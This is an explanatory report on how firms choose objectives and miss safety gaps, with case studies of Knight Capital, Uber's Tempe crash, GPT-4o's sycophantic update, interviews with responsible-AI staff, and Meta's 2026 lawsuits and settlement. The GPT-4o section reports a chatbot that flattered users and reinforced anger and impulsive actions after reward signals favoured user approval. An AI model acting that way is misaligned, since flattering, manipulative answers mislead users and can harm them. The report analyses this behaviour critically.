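The most expensive of these gaps was that Knight's limits were not linked to its orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the screen that displayed them could not stop the router. If Knight had set an automatic limit of $100m (an invented figure) and its positions had grown evenly to their final total of $6.65bn, the router would have stopped after about 40 seconds. Knight would have lost about $7m, assuming losses in proportion to its positions.

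The SEC did not estimate the cost of these checks, but it found that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the loss. If such a check prevented one loss of this size in every 10,000 installations, it would save an average of $46,000 per installation and take a technician perhaps an hour.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5m. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send mistaken orders. In its compliance reviews, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and likewise did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Oversight fits this case best among the usual causes of a gap.

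Knight was working to a deadline. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, four weeks before it opened, and Knight began installing its code on 27 July. But the SEC did not find that haste caused the mistake, and the code that did the damage had been on the servers for years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The penalty, under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access, was small by comparison. The error gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones, but Knight bore most of the cost. Its share of the harm, λ in the accident model, was therefore close to one, yet it took far too little care. Raising its share further would probably not have helped, because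 a firm cannot take account of a loss that nobody there has imagined.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

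| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
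| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator and gradual slowing |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It was programmed to expect vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes, but not to expect that a person might walk across the road away from a crossing. It could still predict such a path from a pedestrian's movements, provided it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where the object had been. As a result, it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds as she walked steadily across the road, but did not predict that she would enter the car's lane.

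Uber knew that people cross roads in this way. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber knew the software had this gap and relied on the operator to compensate for it.

#### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then withheld braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent a crash without exceeding those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Business Insider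 reported that Uber had forbidden the car to slam on the brakes in an emergency, which is broadly right but leaves out the case where the car could still stop in time.

Uber said it added the delay because of false alarms, which can be dangerous because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its software in control, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could make sense in a system still under development, but objected that Uber had combined it with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, without enough other protection.

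The one-second delay probably contributed less to Herzberg's death than the software's incorrect predictions in the preceding four seconds, when a correct one would have left time to stop. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres away when the delay began. Braking immediately within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the software could increase its braking only slowly. Reaching a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared at once would have reduced it to about 18 mph.

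#### Two layers of protection removed

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test with a dummy also found that the standard car could stop or slow substantially.

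The other layer was a second employee in the car, who recorded notable events on a laptop while the first watched the road. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who had a simpler tablet for the notes. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles Uber could log with each pair of drivers. To illustrate with invented figures, if an operator cost $20 an hour and a car averaged 20 mph, a second operator would add $1 to the cost of each mile.

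The remaining operator in Tempe was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. They get worse at it as the system gets better, because there is less to keep them alert. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but seldom reviewed the footage. In the footage it did review between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

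#### Warnings and pressure

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, e-mailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers to warn that the software was dangerous and the operators were badly trained (The Information, *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*). Fortune (2018) quotes his complaint that in February a car was "damaged nearly every other day". That rate is far higher than the 37 incidents in the NTSB's records suggest, perhaps because Miller counted minor damage or cars under human control. He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Uber had little time to act on the e-mail, but some employees had already objected when it removed the second operator, according to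 New York Times reporting relayed by Morris (2018) in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*.

Much of the evidence of commercial pressure comes from the same reporting. Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, and its new chief executive had considered closing the project, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. 12News reports that Uber's cars were struggling to travel 13 miles between human interventions, while those of its rival Waymo averaged about 5,600 miles on Californian roads. Managers also pressed engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration, which meant having it ignore some of what it detected, according to a summary of Business Insider's investigation in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The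 Company Deserves Some Fault*.

If that account is right, the software's design involved a direct trade-off between comfort and caution. But the account comes second-hand from unnamed insiders. The NTSB's probable-cause finding cites an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber, Herzberg's own actions and weak oversight by Arizona, and does not mention a launch date. There is stronger evidence that Uber accepted less protection in return for more test driving, because Uber itself gave more test driving as its reason for using one operator.

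Uber stopped testing for nine months after the crash. By the time it resumed, its software took into account that people might cross anywhere, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and no longer delayed braking. Uber had also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command took priority, so the Volvo system could stay on. Two people again rode in each car. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

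These fixes took real engineering work, but Uber was evidently able to do it once it stopped driving. It reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, though by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. The technical obstacles explain why Uber switched off the Volvo system, but not why it kept testing at full speed, with one operator, before it had an adequate replacement.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

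In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The failure involved both an objective and the checks on it.

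To tune a chatbot, OpenAI has it write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and trains it to produce more answers like the highest-rated ones. The signals have different weights, much like the predicted likes and comments in a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

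Individually harmless changes can add up. In a hypothetical system, the weight on user approval starts at zero and two changes each add 0.4, raising it to 0.8.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Score with one change (weight 0.4) | Score with both (weight 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.32 |

Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but the two together put the flattering answer first. Only a test of the finished model that measured flattery could detect the reversal. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

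The finished model generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If people approve of flattery, it will raise both the model's reward and its test results, so the test was a poor check on the new signal.

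Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures, and it launched the model because users had responded well.

That choice was harder to avoid at the time than it is to criticise now. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of bad updates and 20 per cent of good ones, their unease raises the chance that an update is bad from 10 to about 31 per cent. At these invented rates, cancelling every update that made testers uneasy would waste a lot of good work, but a short delay to find out what was bothering them would often be worthwhile.

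OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage flattery, so the gap was known. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI did not say what a sycophancy test would have cost. Its promise to add one came within days of withdrawing the update, which suggests that the test had been missing more because it was a low priority than because it was difficult to build.

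The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Monitoring after launch caught the problem reasonably quickly, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many were exposed within a few days. Flattery was also easy for users to notice, and a less obvious fault could have lasted much longer.

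OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared that week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company disclosed the testers' unease only in its second post, on 2 May. Neither post attributes the launch to a competitor or a deadline. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, but that pace does not prove that it rushed this one. The posts do show a less direct commercial influence, since OpenAI used approval from users as a training signal, a test result and its stated reason for launching.

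In its first post, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would correct for flattery that people soon tire of, much as longer experiments corrected Google's view of extra adverts, but not for flattery that people keep enjoying while it harms them. OpenAI would therefore still need a separate measure of flattery itself.

In the second post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' judgement, and let some users try updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. This would make the model's behaviour a guardrail in the sense used for feeds, a constraint that popularity could not override.

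Outsiders soon began comparing these statements with the company's conduct, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) did that July. The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because the public seldom hears about an update that a company holds back. OpenAI could show that it runs the tests by publishing sycophancy scores with each release. To show that the results can block a popular update, it would also have to disclose the launches it had stopped.

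## Interviews with the people who set objectives

Researchers who interview a firm's staff, or work alongside them, can see how people choose an objective before anything has gone wrong, whereas accident investigators start from a failure and work backwards. Most of these interview and workplace studies are small, and they mainly record the views of people who were willing to talk.

### How "a good lead" became a credit score

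Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, follow one such choice in detail. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. While there, the researcher carried out more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, analysts and executives, and wrote over 400 pages of field notes.

The project was for CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary. CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores or little credit history, and sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. To use machine learning for this, the team needed a target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table shows how the target changed.

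| Target | Why the team chose it | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the lead | Dealers who get good leads keep paying CarCorp | Staff disagreed about what quality meant |
| Whether the person can get finance | Everyone agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business | Dealers have different rules for approving loans |
| Whether a particular dealer would finance the person | It allows for those differences | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
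| The person's credit score range | Scores strongly affect approval, and CarCorp had ranges for about a tenth of its leads | Different suppliers used overlapping ranges |
| Whether the score is above 500 | Market research suggested that approval was much likelier above 500 | The model could not sort people close to 500 |

CarCorp handled almost two million leads in 2017, but dealers had little reason to report their decisions. US law also prevented CarCorp from looking up exact credit scores without people's consent. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a target they could build from the data they had.

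The last target failed because one common range, 476 to 525, included people on both sides of the cutoff. For this group, the models did little better than chance. Free tax data did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help before buying it, and he found its description unconvincing. The company did not buy the data, and stopped the project two months later.

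These changes would have mattered to borrowers. Suppose 100 people have a score of 480, and one dealer would lend to 30 of them while the others would lend to none. A system that matches people to dealers would send all 100 to that dealer, and 30 would get a loan, whereas a system that passes on only people with scores above 500 would send none. However, Passi and Barocas point out that matching would repeat any prejudice in dealers' past decisions, while a score threshold might introduce dealers to people they would otherwise overlook. They do not think either target is clearly fairer, and the staff never explicitly discussed which one was.

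CarCorp's business model explains part of this. Dealers paid for the leads, so every version of the target measured what a borrower was worth to a dealer, not whether the loan would be good for the borrower. But the team gave up on predicting dealers' decisions because it lacked the data, even though that target would have served the dealers better than a credit score. A firm can therefore end up with a crude proxy even when a better one would make it more money.

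This was a single project. The researchers chose it because the changes in its target were especially visible, but they saw similar changes in other projects. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), which interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, found that they also built their targets from data they already had. Spending probably became the proxy for illness in the hospital software in a similar way.

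### Harm that nobody has the job of measuring

Once a system has an objective, someone still has to look for what that objective leaves out. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied how product teams look for unfairness, meaning that a system works worse for some groups than for others. They interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning products.

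Teams usually searched for security flaws in advance, but looked into unfairness only after a complaint. One engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". About half of the survey respondents said it was very accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release, despite testing with users. Only 23 per cent of the roughly 70 people asked said it was very accurate that their team had fairness metrics. More than a third of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

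Some fixes were simple. One team's system often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". But developers who wanted to correct a problem with more data often could not say how much they needed, and one complained of waiting two weeks to learn whether each attempt had worked. When a search team tried to show a wider range of people in results for "CEO", which mostly showed white men, many users disliked the idea of the company "manipulating" what they saw.

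For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on "responsible AI", the industry's term for efforts to make AI systems fair, accountable and safe. Eleven did this work in their own time, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One recalled that when the subject was raised, colleagues asked, "Whose job is this?"

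Employers most often judged these people on work that brought in revenue. Some had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost, even when those measures did not fit. Volunteers struggled to include the work in their performance reviews. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this problem when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. A gap can also stay open without any manager deciding to leave it open, because nobody is responsible for closing it.

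A few organisations in the study had gone further, by setting up internal review boards, sharing responsibility across the teams that build a product, or making the work part of somebody's paid role. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations more commonly acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Staff used that pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

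### Review just before launch

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that audited Facebook's job adverts, interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies. These staff said that colleagues were generally friendly and willing to help, but that difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money for extra tests or new data, and company leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind.

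Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. By then, a suggestion that might have been easy to adopt earlier could mean missing the deadline. Similarly, the firm in the accident model rejected a constraint that it would have accepted at the start. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project while it was still an idea. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at that stage and sent sensitive products to a committee, and most of these interviewees approved of the process.

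Employees' promotions depended on meeting launch dates and improving the companies' main measures of success, which staff called "North Star" metrics. Dave, who worked in trust and safety (the teams that deal with abuse and fraud on a platform), said that quarterly goals for revenue or monthly users would "get in the way" however much people wanted to do a good job. He had once been told that persuading the chief executive to include ethics among the North Star metrics would change everything.

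Without such a metric or a formal power to stop a launch, ethics staff relied on persuasion. Some avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. Frequent reorganisations made this harder by breaking up the relationships staff depended on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

Raising concerns could be risky. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said that openly calling for more caution was "a risky thing to do" because the process did not provide for it. Dave left an earlier employer because he expected to be the one who would find a serious problem near launch and have to tell everyone, with no protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

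### Who has to prove what

James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement, had the job of finding evidence for measures that would slow users down. To persuade managers, his team had to show that the company would lose more money without such a measure than with it. He never saw strong enough evidence while he was there. The company's data systems were not set up to produce it, and the harm had not yet happened.

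This standard of proof can make a company less careful than its own profits justify. Suppose a limit on resharing posts would cost $2m a year in revenue, and staff believe it would remove a one-in-five chance of a scandal that would cost the company $20m. The expected saving is $4m, so the limit is worth adopting on commercial grounds alone. But if managers won't adopt it without proof that the scandal will happen, staff can't persuade them, because the scandal probably won't happen. The lost revenue is easier to prove, since an A/B test can measure it within weeks.

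Asking for evidence is still reasonable, because some proposed constraints would cost a lot and achieve little. But companies apply the demand unevenly. In James's account, features that raised engagement went ahead by default, while anyone who wanted to restrain them had to prove their case. Even strong evidence is not always enough, as Facebook's staff found when they proposed a lower weight for angry reactions in 2019.

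Some of the expected drawbacks may also be imaginary. Product teams often assumed that a fairness measure would make their models less accurate, but Dave said he had not seen this happen. Ali and colleagues report his experience without test results, so it is a reason to check the assumption but doesn't show that it is generally wrong.

### What has changed since

Companies now pay more attention to these problems than they did in 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry staff published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never tested for fairness, and the rest usually improvised. Since 2023, more have described established tests, specialist jobs, and checks that begin while a team is still defining the problem. At some companies, documenting how a model performs counts towards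 staff performance targets.

Most of this comparison is between different groups of people, so some of the change could reflect who took part. One study in the review avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and those people also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. However, Deng and colleagues conclude that many staff still lack the training and support to act on their concerns. The review is not fully independent of the earlier work, since its authors include Barocas, Holstein and two of Holstein's original co-authors.

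The incentives appear to have changed less. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers who worked with generative AI named uncertainty, unclear responsibility and a lack of incentives as the main obstacles to using it responsibly. They relied on other teams to raise ethical problems and often left decisions about them to more senior managers. The question "Whose job is this?" remains, and it has become harder in one respect, because the managers often knew little about the models their products were built on.

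Trust and safety staff describe a more direct conflict. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that "company-level metrics like growth and engagement are in opposition with content moderation". Participants found many harms hard to measure, but said that safety metrics often conflicted with company goals even when the measurements were reliable. Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. Another participant said that platforms do care about harm to some extent.

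New specialist roles can also disappear. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that several companies closed or sharply cut their ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Repeatedly raising concerns can exhaust those who remain. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes "emotional and moral fatigue" among people who keep pressing for fairness in companies focused on speed and performance metrics.

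### Who agreed to talk

These studies are much better at explaining how a gap can stay open than at showing how often it happens. Rakova and colleagues found their 26 interviewees through personal recommendations. Even if they had picked them at random, the true share of people doing this work unpaid could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths. Holstein and colleagues also used personal recommendations, and they sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press. They acknowledge that their interviewees may therefore have been unusually motivated to fix problems.

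Refusals could bias the results in either direction. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Some may have had worse experiences that they could not discuss, while people with no complaint may have seen little reason to take part. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) draws on 11 interviews with members of recommender teams, conducted in 2022. Some of these participants also feared revealing confidential information, so the researchers offered to take notes instead of recording.

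The largest omission is the view of senior managers. An employee whose proposal fails may never learn what else the company was considering, or whether the proposal would have blocked harmless content. Ali and colleagues did interview one director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because a small team could not audit every product, each product team had its own standards, and launches already went through review. He added that ethical problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company.

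Siva's point about scale is serious, since a central team of a dozen people could not check thousands of changes a year. But a launch review that relies on the usual metrics will miss problems those metrics don't measure, and academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Other managers may not know that help exists. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The other five are therefore very unlikely to have considered such a team's advice and rejected it in favour of revenue.

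## Lawsuits and settlements

James, the intern, could not show managers what going without safeguards would cost the company. In 2026, American courts began to put figures on that cost. In the accident model, a firm takes more care when it expects to pay a larger share of the harm, and lawsuits are the most direct way to raise that share. But a firm that expects to be sued can keep its objective and add limits around it, make fewer claims about safety, or simply pay.

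### Two verdicts in March

On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6m to a woman who said that using their platforms as a child had caused her depression and anxiety. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

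Even if Meta paid the whole $6m, that would equal about 16 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The verdict matters because so many people have made similar claims. Enikos.gr's *Meta*, relaying the New York Times, describes the case as the first of nine test cases that a California judge chose from thousands. The plaintiffs object to features such as endless scrolling and personalised feeds, rather than to particular posts. This helps them avoid Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

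In the New Mexico case, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of making false statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated child sexual exploitation. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375m, PPC Land reports. A company can avoid this kind of liability by correcting its public statements without changing its feed, so the negligence claim in Los Angeles puts more pressure on companies to change the design.

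### New Mexico's nuisance ruling

A judge heard the second phase of the New Mexico case without a jury from 4 to 22 May, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, which in law means something that harms public health or safety. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed and ordered Meta to pay another $567m. Of this, $420m will pay for treatment for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026), and most of the rest will go towards awareness and prevention.

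Biedscheid compared the psychological harm Meta's platforms do to children with the pollution from factories, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Pollution is economists' standard example of an externality, and the order makes Meta pay part of the cost of addressing the harm.

The ruling went less far on the feed itself. Biedscheid reportedly declined to order changes to the algorithm, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He held that Section 230 did not bar the nuisance claim, but Tech Policy Press reports that he was more cautious about issues that might run "afoul" of the law. Press accounts differ on other features. DW reports that Meta must "overhaul" how its apps work for young users in the state, while MLex's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies* (2026)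 quotes Biedscheid as writing that his decision "does not seek to close or demolish Meta's platforms". Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children online (KANW, 2026).

Leaving the algorithm to Meta could be sensible, since its engineers know far more about ranking than a judge does, but only if Meta pays less when it causes less harm. A factory owner who is charged for pollution, for example, can look for the cheapest way to reduce it. The $567m is a fixed sum, which Meta will owe whether or not it changes the ranking. Its financial reason to make changes is the prospect of another lawsuit.

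### The settlement with 47 states

The next lawsuit came to trial within two weeks, on 18 August, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to court in Oakland, seeking about $200bn in penalties as well as changes to its platforms. On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate deal for just over $1bn. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

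Meta will pay the 47 states and the other signatories at least $12.1bn over ten years, and up to $17.1bn if its rivals accept similar terms (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). The table groups the main terms for users under 18 by the part of the system they affect. Most of the terms are taken from the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

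| Part of the system | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Objective | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised |
| Constraints | Two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined; no access from midnight to 6am; no notifications at night or in school hours; no cosmetic surgery filters; hidden like counts |
| Monitoring | An independent auditor; replies to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours |

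The settlement apparently leaves the default ranking unchanged, so a teenager who changes no settings will still get a feed that Meta ranks by its own objective, for up to two hours a day. The option to leave that feed may have little effect, since few users adjust such controls. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, who objected that the settlement relies on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". It also quotes Mick Tobin, a youth advocate, who welcomed the chance to switch the algorithm off.

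Parents can also lift the time limit and the night block, which weakens the agreement's main constraints. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but, according to the Daily Journal, asked how teenagers might get around the controls and how the restrictions would apply to those whose parents are unwilling or unable to supervise their accounts. Tom McBrien of EPIC, a privacy group, said more would be needed to address the "abusive underlying data practices" that drive the harms.

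The auditor may be the most useful part of the settlement for specifying objectives. Unlike most outside researchers, the auditor can examine raw data and internal documents and interview staff. Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

The auditor's job is to check whether Meta has carried out the agreed measures and whether they work, which is a narrower question than whether the ranking serves teenagers well. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents could not use them to compare platforms. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted the company to be judged on an independent measure of the harm young people experience. Such a target would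 give Meta a reason to change the ranking if it caused that harm, without a court having to specify the changes.

### The clause about rivals

Meta will pay the last $5bn of the settlement, nearly 30 per cent of the total, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules for teenagers. For Meta to owe this money, Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok would also each have to pay the states about $5.3bn, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Snap is probably exempt from paying because, as ComplexDiscovery reports, the payment condition covers only companies with annual profits above $10bn.

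If the rivals sign up, Meta's own limits also become stricter. The table uses California's summary of the terms.

| | Meta alone | With rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Meta's total payment | $12.1bn | $17.1bn |

The rivals can meet the condition by settling with the states, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or complying voluntarily in a way that can be verified. The condition could lapse if a similar new app attracts at least five million teenagers who use it for half an hour a day for four months in a row.

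Meta gave its reason publicly in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), writing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us" (News From The States). The same reasoning appears in the earlier table of two competing feeds, where a firm that adopts a costly constraint alone earns less than one that refuses. Unusually for a company, Meta wrote this reasoning into a contract and attached a price to it.

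Data on teenagers' phone use partly support Meta. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* describes a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that used phone records from 2020 to 2025 for 1,803 young Android users. Meta's apps accounted for only about a fifth of the time these users spent on the five platforms studied. The researchers estimated how many teenagers each rule would have affected.

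| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Block from midnight to 6am | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| No notifications from 10pm to 7am | 64.4% | 86.2% |

The first row suggests that the time limit will do little to change Meta's incentives, because more than nine in ten teenagers in the study were already below it. If a teenager spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram, Meta still gains from every extra minute. The limit removes Meta's reason to make the feed more tempting only for teenagers who would otherwise exceed it, such as those who would spend three hours a day, because they can't stay on any longer. The night block would affect far more teenagers.

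The figures should be treated with caution. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, Dimitri Christakis, have served as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits. If the 63.1 per cent refers to total time on all five platforms, separate two-hour limits for each company would affect fewer people. The study also measured teenagers' phone use before the settlement, so it does not show whether they would switch apps, as users in the toxicity experiment seemed to do.

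The clause still does not prove that competition kept Meta's limits weak, because a company that has to explain weak limits has an obvious reason to blame its rivals. The promise may also have cost Meta little. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the extra payments would ever fall due. If Meta put the chance at one in ten, a promise of $5bn had an expected cost of $500m but added the full $5bn to the headline figure.

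The states now have a strong reason to pursue Meta's rivals. If Google and TikTok each paid $5.3bn, which would trigger Meta's extra payment, the states would collect about $16bn more. Calvert, who studies technology policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the clause gives both companies a way to avoid future litigation. But if a rival settles on easier terms, Meta can ask for the same treatment, which may weaken the standard. Meta must also offer all the states any stricter terms it agrees with one of them. Morris reported after the settlement that the states' cases against TikTok, YouTube and Snap were still unresolved.

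### A deterrent or a fee

The maximum of $17.1bn, spread over ten years, is $1.71bn a year. This is 0.85 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201bn, or about three days' sales. The guaranteed part is 0.6 per cent of that revenue a year. According to PPC Land, the states must label at least half of the payments as restitution. American tax law lets companies deduct restitution but not fines. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, deducting half of the maximum would save Meta about $1.8bn.

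Meta's shares closed up about 1 per cent on the day of the settlement, after rising by as much as 4 per cent (Daily Legal News (2026)). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to join and called the payments "peanuts". New Mexico went to trial instead, and its two awards total $942m, or about $450 for each of its 2.1 million residents. The settlement is worth at most about $60 for each resident of the places that signed. An appeal could reduce New Mexico's total, and its case also covered child sexual exploitation, but the difference helps to explain why Meta preferred to settle.

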